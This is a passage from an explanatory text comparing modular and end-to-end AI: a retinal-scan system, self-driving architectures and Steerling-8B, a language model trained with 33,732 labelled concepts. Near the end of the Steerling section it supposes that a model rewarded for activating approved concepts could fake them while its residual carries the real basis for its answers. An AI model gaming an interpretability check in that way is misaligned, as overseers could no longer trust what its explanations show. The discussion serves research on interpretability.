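The SCoBots used a list of objects, instead of the screen itself, to choose their moves. Engineers have also separated describing a scene from acting on it in systems where mistakes matter far more. One system for an eye hospital maps the tissues in a scan before it recommends a referral, and many self-driving cars locate the vehicles and pedestrians around them before they plan a path. People can inspect this description, and engineers can try to improve the part that produces it without changing the part that uses it.

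### From scan to tissue map to referral

Eye clinics use optical coherence tomography (OCT), which measures how near-infrared light reflects from the retina and builds a three-dimensional image. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, describe a system that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London developed to read these scans in two steps:

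1. A segmentation network labels each point of the scan with one of 15 types, which include healthy layers of the retina, signs of disease and flaws in the image. The result is a tissue map.
2. A classification network receives only the tissue map. It estimates the probability of several diagnoses and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

Eye doctors marked tissues by hand on 877 scans to train the first network. They marked only about three of the 128 slices in each scan, so the total work was equivalent to marking about 21 full scans. The second network learned from the first network's maps of 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, with a clinical label for each scan. The two networks were trained sequentially, as in the knee models, so the first network's training did not reward maps that carried hidden clues about the diagnosis.

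Some parts of a scan are ambiguous even to specialists, so the team trained five copies of each network. Where the five maps differ, a clinician can see that the scan allows more than one reading.

The researchers tested the system on 997 new patients. They determined the correct referral from each patient's later records, which contained information that nobody had at the first visit. The system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5% of patients. Eight experts judged the same scans. The best two were wrong on 6.7% and 6.8% of patients, and the system did significantly better than the other six. When the experts could also see a photograph of the back of the eye and the clinical notes, five of them came close to the system's performance. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

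De Fauw and colleagues also trained an end-to-end network that went straight from the raw scan to a referral. Its error rate was 5.5%, the same as the two-step system's, so using the tissue map neither raised nor lowered accuracy on this task. This result weakens the paper's argument that single black-box networks typically need millions of labelled scans, because the team had only about 16,000 from this type of scanner for training and tuning.

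### A new scanner and one retrained network

The advantage of two steps became clear when the researchers switched to another make of scanner. Different makes produce noticeably different images, and the system had learned from only one.

| Scanner | Scans marked by hand | Scans with referral labels | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 877 | 14,884 | 55 of 997 (5.5%) |
| New, before retraining | None added | None added | 54 of 116 (46.6%) |
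| New, after retraining | 152 added | None added | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |

Before retraining, the first network wrongly labelled unfamiliar-looking tissue in the new device's scans as extra layers of retina, and its five copies produced very different maps. The team marked 152 scans from the new device and retrained the first network on old and new scans together. They could leave the second network unchanged because a patch of fluid has the same label on a tissue map whichever device took the scan.

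Bonsai's engineers had hoped to reuse skills in this way but tested only one task. The eye-scan team replaced one component and measured the result, so their study is good evidence for modular design. But the test was small. With four errors in 116 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. On a third make of scanner, for which the hospital had only 61 scans, retraining with six marked scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

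The results for the new scanner don't include the end-to-end network. That network might also have recovered after training on a few hundred new scans, but each scan would have needed a confirmed referral, which is harder to obtain than a marked slice.

The tissue map also made the failure easy to find. A clinician looking at the maps from the new scanner would have seen retinal layers that don't exist, whereas a wrong grade from an end-to-end knee grader doesn't show what caused it.

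However, De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that some diagnoses may depend on information that a map with one label per point doesn't hold, such as the degree of inflammation. They suggest adding further channels for it.

*The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* reports a loss of this kind. Replacing each retinal layer with a flat colour discarded detail and worked less well for classification than marking the boundaries and keeping the texture visible. The map lets a clinician check whether the first network marked the fluid correctly, but it doesn't show why the second network classified it as urgent.

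### Modular and end-to-end driving

A car on a motorway has to keep its lane and adjust its speed to the traffic. A modular system divides the work roughly like this:

1. Detect. One module finds vehicles in the camera images, another finds them in the radar signal, and a third merges the results. A further module finds the lanes.
2. Predict. The next module estimates where each vehicle is going, for example that the car on the right is about to cut in.
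3. Plan. A planning module chooses what to do, such as following the car in front at a greater distance.
4. Control. The last module turns the plan into steering and acceleration.

An end-to-end system replaces these modules with one network that turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. The network usually learns from recordings of human drivers. The idea goes back at least to a 1989 project called ALVINN.

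### The argument that modules need fewer examples

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that dividing a system into meaningful parts can greatly reduce the number of training examples it needs. Both work at Mobileye, which sells modular driving systems.

It is hard to test whether a car is very safe. Suppose that the highest acceptable failure rate is ε. A car that fails twice as often fails on average once in 1/(2ε) examples. If engineers test far fewer examples than that, they will probably see no failures whether the car is acceptable or twice as dangerous, so they can't tell which one they have. They therefore need on the order of 1/ε examples just to check an end-to-end system.

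Modules offer a way around this if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. In the following illustration, with invented numbers, an accident happens only when all three events occur at the same moment:

- another vehicle is in a dangerous position (1 moment in 100)
- the camera module misses it (1 in 1,000)
- the radar module misses it (1 in 1,000)

If the events are independent, the accident rate is 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100 million. A detector that makes no mistakes in 3,000 random tests very probably has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, so a few thousand tests of each detector can support the calculation. Showing the same accident rate by testing the whole car would take about 300 million moments without an accident.

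Real events are rarely independent, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a weaker condition. Event A is "c-approximately independent" of event B if:

P(A | B) ≤ c × P(A)

B makes A at most c times as likely. If this holds for each of T events given the events before it, the probability that all T happen is at most c^T times the product of their separate probabilities. For three events that each have a probability of one in a million, with c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10^−18.

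They defend the condition by pointing out that a vehicle in a dangerous position is usually close, and so easier to detect, while strange vehicles are more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. That is reasonable for position and detection, but less obviously so for two detectors, because both might miss an overturned lorry. If the radar module misses 10%, rather than 0.1%, of the dangerous vehicles that the camera module missed, the accident rate in the illustration rises to 1 in a million.

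Checking the condition takes data too. A dangerous vehicle that the camera module misses turns up once in 100,000 moments. To confirm that the radar module misses only 1 in 1,000 of these vehicles, engineers would need about 3,000 of them, or 300 million moments of driving, the same amount as the direct test required. They could confirm the weaker figure of 10% with about 30 cases, or 3 million moments. Most of the reduction in data therefore comes from prior knowledge, not from the modules. Modules do help engineers use that knowledge, because engineers who know they need vehicles that the camera misses can search for them or stage them.

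The argument also needs a complete list of modules. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that accidents almost never happen while every module works properly, and give a burst tyre as an exception. If nobody built a module for a police officer's hand signals, a crash caused by ignoring them would be another exception. Their proof covers how many examples it takes to verify a system, not to train one. They expect end-to-end training to need several orders of magnitude more examples, but they don't prove it.

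More recent theory covers training, though for models that produce an answer in a series of steps, as language models do. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that when a model is trained on every correct step, the number of examples it needs does not have to grow with the number of steps. When it is trained only on final answers, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of steps. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives a lower bound of this kind for all end-to-end methods on the hardest tasks.

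Learning an intermediate step can also be harder than learning the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the individual step is hard to learn but the final answer is always the same, so an end-to-end learner has nothing to learn. Similarly, a driving module that had to identify the species of every roadside tree would need many labels that the car never uses.

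### What a chain of modules loses

In the accident calculation, probabilities multiply because every safeguard has to fail, whereas in a chain of modules, one failure can be enough to make the final output wrong. If detection, prediction and planning are each right 99% of the time, and no module recovers from another's mistakes, the whole chain is right about 97% of the time (0.99³).

*A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, an engineer's blog post, points out that errors can also grow as they pass from one module to the next. A detector might place a cyclist half a metre too far to the left. The prediction module then forecasts that she will turn across the car's path, and the planner brakes hard for no reason. Passing on uncertainty as well as a best guess can limit this, and the retinal system did so by giving its second network several maps of the same scan.

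The description that passes between modules can also leave out something important. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that programmers of early systems might record a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its indicator was on. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the publication that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. For example, a pedestrian who turns her head towards the road may be about to cross, but a planner that receives only her position and speed can't respond to the head turn.

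Mobileye researchers Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) accept in *Autonomous decisions* that a fixed description of the scene introduces bias, because it may not be rich enough to reflect reality. They argue that the bias can be small enough in practice, and cite Waymo's cars as proof.

Tesla's vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, prefers a single network for both perception and decisions. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, one of his examples is a car that must choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. He argues that such judgments are easier to learn from human drivers than to write as rules. Training the whole network together also uses driving errors to adjust the parts that perceive the scene, joint tuning that Bonsai's frozen skills lacked.

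### The bitter lesson

Elluswamy also appeals to a broader argument from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton, who had helped develop the options framework 20 years earlier, argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. Methods that make better use of growing computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake those systems.

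Sutton draws his evidence from history, starting with the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods for discovering structure rather than what people have already discovered.

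Sutton's argument is a serious objection to concept hierarchies, which consist of structure that experts specify. The retinal result fits his argument fairly well, since a network without the tissue map did equally well on the original scanner. But Sutton writes about performance, not about whether anyone can check a system before trusting it. His examples also come from fields where systems can practice extensively and mistakes do little harm. A program can lose a million games of Go without hurting anyone, but serious car crashes are too rare to provide many examples, and causing more would hurt people.

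To show how slowly rare cases arrive, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, and 1,000 different dangerous situations that each occur once in a billion hours of driving. The fleet meets one of these situations a day on average. Making the cars ten times safer means fixing 900 of them, which they estimate would take about three years. It would take about six, because the fleet meets an unfixed situation less often after each fix. They made up this distribution and admit that nobody knows the real one. Modular systems face rare cases too, so the example supports modules only if they can learn about such cases sooner.

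A plausible reason they could is that a tractor stands at the side of the road far more often than it blocks the car's path. A detector can learn from every tractor in view, but a network that learns only from steering and braking learns little from a tractor that affects neither.

### What the companies built in 2025 and 2026

Waymo relies much less on separate modules than it once did, but still uses them. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three main parts. A fast encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and outputs the objects it detects. A slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. A decoder then uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car.

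The model's parts exchange learned vectors, which are lists of numbers whose meaning nobody prescribes. Training adjusts all the parts together. The model also outputs named objects and road features. A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) criticises both the old collection of specialised detectors, which it calls "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain, and pure end-to-end networks, which it says risk failures that are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, and neither account gives figures comparing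 the approaches.

Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end network a few years ago. According to notes on a talk that Elluswamy gave in October 2025, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, one difficulty is that the network has to connect about two billion pieces of input, mostly from 30 seconds of video, with two outputs, the next steering and acceleration commands. Others are interpretability, safety guarantees and evaluation. Tesla has built tools to help with these, including one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, according to Teslarati.

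Mobileye separates perception from decision most clearly. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, along with fixed safety rules that the system doesn't have to learn. Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the company is also adding a layer for slower reasoning about social context. General Motors uses the same name for its approach, and GM's *Compound AI* proposes to keep end-to-end learning and restore structure where it matters most.

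Understanding AI concludes that the companies differ less than their marketing suggests. Although Wayve, a British company, promotes a single network, its own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Waymo has also built EMMA, a research model close to the pure end-to-end design. EMMA predicts driving paths, objects and road features from camera images, but its developers found that it was weak at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power to run.

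### Joint training with named outputs

Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI that "end-to-end" can describe how engineers train a system rather than how they arrange it. Engineers can keep modules with separate jobs and still train them all together on a single driving error. To keep the intermediate outputs meaningful, they can also penalise the system when the objects it names differ from the labels, as in the jointly trained knee model. If that penalty has too little weight, the outputs can stop matching their names here too.

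If the planner receives only a list of named objects, the system is a bottleneck. Correcting an object then changes the plan, but the planner has no information about anything the list omits. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe an alternative in which a shared network splits into two branches, one for driving commands and one for the scene description. Training the network to detect every tractor improves the shared part, so the car needs fewer examples of tractors in its path.

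In that design, the description does not affect how the car drives. Deleting a pedestrian from the list would leave the steering unchanged, just as changing the wing colour did not change the predicted species in the side-by-side bird network. Waymo's design is between the two, and its learned vectors can act as a side channel. A screen that correctly shows a pedestrian is therefore good evidence that the network detected her, but weaker evidence that the car slowed because of her.

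Named objects are still useful for checking a plan. If the list contains a pedestrian and the proposed path runs through her, the checking layer can reject the path without knowing why the planner chose it. Engineers can also test perception separately by comparing the list with what was really there.

A check works best when it doesn't miss the same things as the planner. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but in its 2025 description the main model generates signals for that layer. If the main model misses a pedestrian, the planner and the check could both fail. The result of the accident calculation also depended on independence, and Waymo has not published the figures needed to determine whether its check is independent.

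### What crash records can settle

In December 2025, Waymo reported that, by its own figures, its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers in well over 100 million miles. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the company described its design following a few incidents in which its cars killed pets.

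If the figure is right, it shows that a car with this design can be very safe on the roads where Waymo operates, but not how much the named objects or the checking layer contributed. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. If the two companies' crash rates differ, the cause could be the sensors, the maps, the roads or the architecture.

The available measurements often aren't comparable either. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite public data from 2024 in which Tesla's software went about 300 miles, or roughly 10 hours, between critical interventions by the driver. This figure comes from a competitor and concerns an old version of the software. Because an intervention is not a crash, the figure also can't be compared with injury counts from driverless cars.

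Even a very large driving record is too small to measure the rarest failures reliably. Mobileye's target is one critical failure in 10 million hours. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles amount to about 10 million hours, so a car that exactly met the target would be expected to fail about once. That is too few failures to reliably distinguish it from a car twice as dangerous. Waymo also changed its software during those miles, so they don't test a single system.

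A fair test of architecture would give two systems the same sensors, training data and roads, and change only whether they use a named description of the scene. De Fauw and colleagues could make such a comparison with 997 patients because each version made about 55 mistakes. Two cars near Mobileye's target would each need on the order of 100 million hours of driving before a twofold difference became clear. The hours could be simulated, but the result would then depend on how well the simulator reproduced the rare situations in which the two cars differ.

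## A language model trained with 33,000 labelled concepts

The retinal system needed only 15 labels for everything in a scan. A language model has to handle almost any subject, so a useful list of concepts for it would be thousands of times longer. The largest attempt so far appears to be Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in early 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how they trained it with 33,732 labelled concepts from the start, instead of looking for concepts afterwards. They claim, based on the company's own measurements, that people can trace the model's output to these concepts with little loss of accuracy.

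Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills the blank it can predict with the highest probability, and repeats this until the block is full. It learned to do this by restoring randomly hidden tokens during training. Researchers call this kind of model a diffusion language model.

### Where the concepts came from

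Nobody could write tens of thousands of concepts by hand and then mark them in a trillion tokens of text. The team built a system called Atlas to do both:

1. Tag. Atlas split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers and computer code, into 44 million short chunks. The language model Mistral Small wrote 10 to 15 tags for a typical chunk. For one about rare Pokémon, the tags included "video-games", "how-to" and "technical".
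2. Group. This produced 14 million different tags. Software sorted them by meaning into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would fall together. Mistral Small rated how well each group held together, and Atlas dropped about 17,000 of them.
3. Name. Mistral Small gave each remaining group a short name and a one-sentence description. Atlas then merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts.
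4. Label. A smaller model learned from the tagged chunks to recognise the concepts, and then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

The team chose Mistral Small mainly because its answers followed the required format. If 1% had been malformed, more than 400,000 chunks would have been unusable.

The researchers directly chose less than 0.4% of the concepts, in short lists of about 80 tones, 38 references to demographic groups and 8 topics relevant to AI alignment. They also designed the categories of tag for each kind of document. Software proposed, named and applied the rest of the concepts, as in many of the image classifiers.

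The team then arranged the concepts according to the Library of Congress Classification, which librarians use to organise books. A path might lead from science to mathematics to algebra, and some paths are nine levels deep. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. These shares reflect the mix of documents.

This taxonomy helps people browse the library and draw balanced samples from it, but it isn't part of the language model. The concepts form a flat list inside Steerling-8B, and nothing in the model's training makes a specific concept activate a more general one.

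### How people checked the library

Mistral Small also judged most of the results. It rated how clearly each tag or concept was present in a chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The average was 3.62 for the original tags and 3.50 for the concepts derived from them. It was 2.94 for the labels that the smaller model gave to new text, which are the kind Steerling-8B learned from.

Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success, although the judge's instructions define 2 as a tangential connection or a surface-level mention. The judge had also written the tags and named the concepts, so its ratings might repeat the same mistakes. People rated samples of 50 chunks for the tags and the derived concepts, and their scores were about 0.4 points higher than the judge's.

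A separate study tested whether the names made sense to people. For each concept, the researchers listed words with a high "lift", which is a word's frequency in chunks with that concept divided by its overall frequency. If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about football and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200.

Nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts from across the taxonomy, without the concepts' names. They wrote a name for each list they were given and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. They said yes in 55% of cases and found the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. The rest were borderline.

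Eight people then rated how well several names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the taxonomy | 2.08 |

The design is good, because participants had to find a meaning before they saw any suggestion, and the low scores for the wrong names show that they didn't accept every plausible phrase. But the test covered only 34 of the 33,000 concepts, about one in a thousand. A name can also fit a list of words even when the labels on particular texts are wrong. Nobody asked subject-matter experts whether they would want these distinctions. A contract lawyer might care whether a clause is binding, and a library that groups text mostly by topic could easily lack a concept for that.

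### Splitting a word's score into three parts

For each position in the text, an ordinary language model of this type ends its calculation with a list of numbers called the hidden state. In Steerling-8B the list has 4,096 numbers. To score a candidate word, the model multiplies each number by a weight for that word and adds the results. The word with the highest score is the most likely.

Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before this last step, which rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

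hidden state = labelled part + unlabelled part + residual

A small network gives each labelled concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a direction, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The layer multiplies each concept's direction by its activation and adds the results to get the labelled part. A second network does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, whose meanings nobody specified. The residual is whatever the labelled and unlabelled parts leave out. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at each position.

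This invented example uses a hidden state of only two numbers, (2, 4), and one concept of each type. The weights for the word "goal" are 1 and 0.5, so its score is 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 4.

| Part | Value | Contribution to the score of "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled concept "football" | 0.8 × (1, 1) = (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Unlabelled concept | 0.5 × (2, 5.2) = (1, 2.6) | 1 + 1.3 = 2.3 |
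| Residual | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Total | (2, 4) | 4.0 |

The contributions add up exactly because the last step only multiplies and adds. They would also add up if the network had failed to detect the football. With an activation of 0, the labelled part contributes nothing, the residual grows to (1, 1.4) and contributes 1.7, and the total is still 4. Madsen and colleagues note that with the residual included, the sum always equals the original hidden state. So an exact split isn't evidence that the concepts are right or that the model depends on them. The residual also lets information bypass the labelled concepts, so the layer isn't a bottleneck like those in the knee and bird models.

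### How training gives the labels some work

Since the layer's structure doesn't force the model to rely on concepts, training has to encourage the model to do so. One part of the training objective compares the activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so training uses the probability that the concept is present at one or more of the hidden tokens. If a chunk is labelled "football" and the activations for that concept at three hidden tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784, and training pushes it towards 1. One high activation is enough to make the probability high, so the label doesn't determine which words the concept belongs to.

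Other terms in the objective train the unlabelled concepts to fill in what the true labels leave out, and penalise overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts. The software also drops some of the residual at random during training, so the model can't depend on it completely.

To limit leakage, the team sometimes replaced the predicted labelled part with one calculated from the true labels. This is similar to independent training of a concept bottleneck. In a trial with a smaller model, Mistral Small rated how well each concept's name matched the words that its direction favoured. The average rating rose to about 3.7 out of 5 when the team kept using true labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased out the true labels. The full model was using its own predictions by the end of training and still scored 3.77, so the early use of true labels seems to have had a lasting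 effect.

### How much passes through the labelled part

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a word's score that comes from concepts. They add up the three contributions, ignoring their signs, and divide the combined labelled and unlabelled contributions by that total. The share averaged 87.6% before the model learned to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards.

These figures pool labelled and unlabelled concepts. In the "goal" example, the combined share is (1.2 + 2.3)/4 = 87.5%, but the labelled part supplies only 30%. If the labelled part contributed 0.2 and the unlabelled part 3.3, the combined share would still be 87.5%. The combined share therefore doesn't measure how much of a real prediction depends on the 33,732 labels, the most important figure for a model trained with named concepts.

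Some of the unlabelled concepts have recognisable meanings. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), one responds to British spellings, another to words for "you" in six languages, and another to broken Unicode characters. The company names these concepts by looking at the words whose scores each concept's direction raises most. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model, most unlabelled concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30, and most labelled ones between 0.35 and 0.45, though a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp.

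These names are post-hoc explanations. Three-quarters of the model's concepts are named this way, even though the model was designed to avoid post-hoc explanation. Nobody defined the British spelling concept before training, so there is no label to check its name against, and the words that a concept promotes don't fully show when it activates.

### Accuracy with and without the concept layer

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer at a range of sizes, using both diffusion models and models that write one token after another. They fitted curves to show how prediction error falls as computing power grows, and concluded that the layer imposes a small, fixed penalty.

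The curves leave some doubt about this because they fall faster for models with the layer. Taken literally, they imply that those models will eventually overtake ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to their smallest models, which perform unusually badly because the concept layer holds 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

The paper says its evidence covers three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the budgets it lists for the paired models run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.1 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times more than the largest of these, and it was not paired with a model without the concept layer. Its prediction error was 2.72, close to the 2.61 that the team had extrapolated from small models with the layer. This shows that the team can roughly forecast how such models improve, but not how well an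 ordinary model would have done with the same data and computing power.

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described an earlier design without a residual, in which every prediction had to go through the concepts. They reported that, at three model sizes, its average accuracy on five tests was almost the same as that of ordinary models.

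In the 2026 trials, removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters caused a large and lasting drop in performance, so the team kept it. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible of four continuations, accuracy was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, while guessing would give 25%. The newer design stores its unlabelled concepts in a compressed form that can express only 256 independent directions, which may explain why it needs the residual more than the earlier design did.

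Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the basic versions, and on a different set of six for versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Basic version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
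| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | Not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The basic version scored about 11% below the average of the other models, close to the paper's figure of "approximately 10%". The gap for the instruction version was about 26%. The concept layer may not have caused either gap, because the models also differ in training data, computing power and method. The team found two problems in its training run that were unrelated to the concept layer. It had hidden too many tokens late in training and included too little mathematics and code. Further training partly reversed the effects of these problems.

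The other models in the table are small, and most date from 2023 and 2024. The strongest systems of 2026 are far ahead of all of them and can solve research problems, while the instruction version of Steerling-8B solved 10.4% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. Madsen and colleagues expect the layer to take up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models, but nobody has reported building a model that large with the layer.

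### Turning a concept up or down

A user can amplify a concept by adding its direction to the hidden states in the model's later layers. The researchers tested this on 72 random concepts. Mistral Small rated how strongly each generated text expressed the concept and how well written it was, both from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low.

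| Stage of training | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Early | Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Early | Amplification | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Later | Amplification | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Amplification brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but produced worse writing. Even after further training, amplification's combined score was no better than the early model's score with a plain description in the prompt.

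In the early model, about a third of the concepts never activated, no matter how strongly the researchers added the corresponding directions. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model was not trained with such additions. The network that detects a concept also learns separately from the direction the concept contributes, so adding the direction does not necessarily trigger the detector.

They fixed this with further training on about 400 million individually labelled tokens. Whenever the software added a concept's direction, training pushed that concept's activation towards 1 and raised the scores of words with a high lift for it. In a trial, this improved the steering scores with almost no effect on accuracy. But because the model was trained to respond to added directions, its response is weak evidence that it relies on the same concepts without steering.

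To suppress a concept, the software pushes the hidden states in the opposite direction and lowers the scores of related words. Subtracting all of a concept's contributions also raises the scores of words that the concept lowers. Suppose a publishing concept adds 1.5 to the score of "publisher" and takes 0.5 from the score of "problem". Subtracting twice the concept's contribution lowers "publisher" by 3 but raises "problem" by 1, and a model may then write "problem" for no reason. The team therefore subtracts only the positive contributions, which leaves the score of "problem" unchanged.

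This penalty applies whether or not the concept was active, so it is more like discouraging a list of words than correcting a misread joint space. The model could still write about publishing in other words. Madsen and colleagues give examples of suppression, but their scores measure amplification.

### How faithful the explanation is

Madsen and colleagues divide faithfulness into two parts. Causal faithfulness requires that the concept values take part in the calculation and correctly predict what happens when someone changes them. Semantic faithfulness requires that each name describes what its value encodes, and that concepts account for most of the prediction.

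The causal claim holds for the last step. If someone sets "football" to 0 in the earlier example and keeps the other two parts fixed, the score of "goal" falls by exactly 1.2. The residual must stay fixed because recalculating it would cancel the change. The guarantee covers only one prediction. If the lower score makes the model choose another word, the model recalculates its hidden states for the words that follow, and the split can't be used to predict the result.

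The 32 layers that produce the hidden state remain as opaque as those in any other language model. The concept "football" might activate because of the word "striker", even in an article about a labour dispute. Steerling-8B estimates the influence of each input token with Integrated Gradients, the method that Margeloiu and colleagues applied to bird photographs. It uses a blank as the baseline, which Madsen and colleagues argue is reliable because the model was trained on blanks throughout. However, the method also evaluates points between a blank and a word, on which the model was never trained.

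Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They concede that leakage would make the labels less faithful to what the concepts encode, for instance if a concept called "sports" also encoded gender. Their main check on meaning was to have Mistral Small rate how well each concept's name fits the words it promotes, and the final model scored 3.81 out of 5. This check would miss the gender information if it affected only when the concept activates. Their measure of overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts of the model also got worse in the last stage of training, rising from 1.55 to 2.86.

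A more basic objection from critics is that training a model to match labels may make it look interpretable without the labels driving its decisions. The paper's answer is that the concept values lie on the path from the hidden state to the output, unlike those of a probe attached afterwards. This only partly meets the objection, because the residual makes up for any errors in the labelled part. Randomly removing some of the residual during training gives the concepts a real role, but the pooled figure of 89.3% doesn't show how large a role the labelled ones play.

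Outside researchers could test this directly, since the model is available to them. They could remove only the labelled part and measure how much worse the predictions become. They could also swap in the wrong labels. If accuracy hardly changed, the labels would describe the prediction more than cause it.

### Finding concepts after training

Most researchers who look for concepts in language models start with a trained model. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's hidden states from a few features chosen from a large dictionary. People or another language model then name the features. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used this method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's Claude models.

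Madsen and colleagues object that such features may not be the ones the model uses. They cite 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders with different random starting points produced different features. Autoencoders with random components also did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. By contrast, Steerling-8B's labelled concepts stay the same across training runs because Atlas fixed the list beforehand. Its unlabelled concepts were not fixed in this way, so a second run might produce different ones.

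Searching for concepts after training has a large practical advantage, because researchers can apply it to an existing model, even a very capable one, without labelling billions of chunks of text or retraining the model. At present, people who want to study the concepts in the strongest systems have to work this way. Developers would have to commit to Guide Labs' approach before training begins.

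Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model for the concepts it uses as well as for what it writes. This would make the critics' objection more serious, because a model rewarded for activating approved concepts could learn to activate them while the residual carried the information that determined its answer.

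## Whether concept explanations help people

The people who matched names to word lists for Steerling-8B only judged whether the names made sense. Someone who works with a concept model has to use its concept names, and an explanation that helps with one task may not help with another. Seeing the concept scores for a knee may help a radiologist predict the model's grade without helping her notice that one of the scores is wrong. She may also change a score and end up with a worse grade than she would have given on her own.

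### Predicting the model's answer

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how well 125 people recruited online could predict an image classifier's output. Each participant looked at 10 photographs and tried to work out which of four kinds of scene the classifier had chosen. Three groups ticked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and software used a formula to turn the ticks into a score for each scene. In one formula, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. A fourth group saw example images of each scene instead of concepts.

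| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
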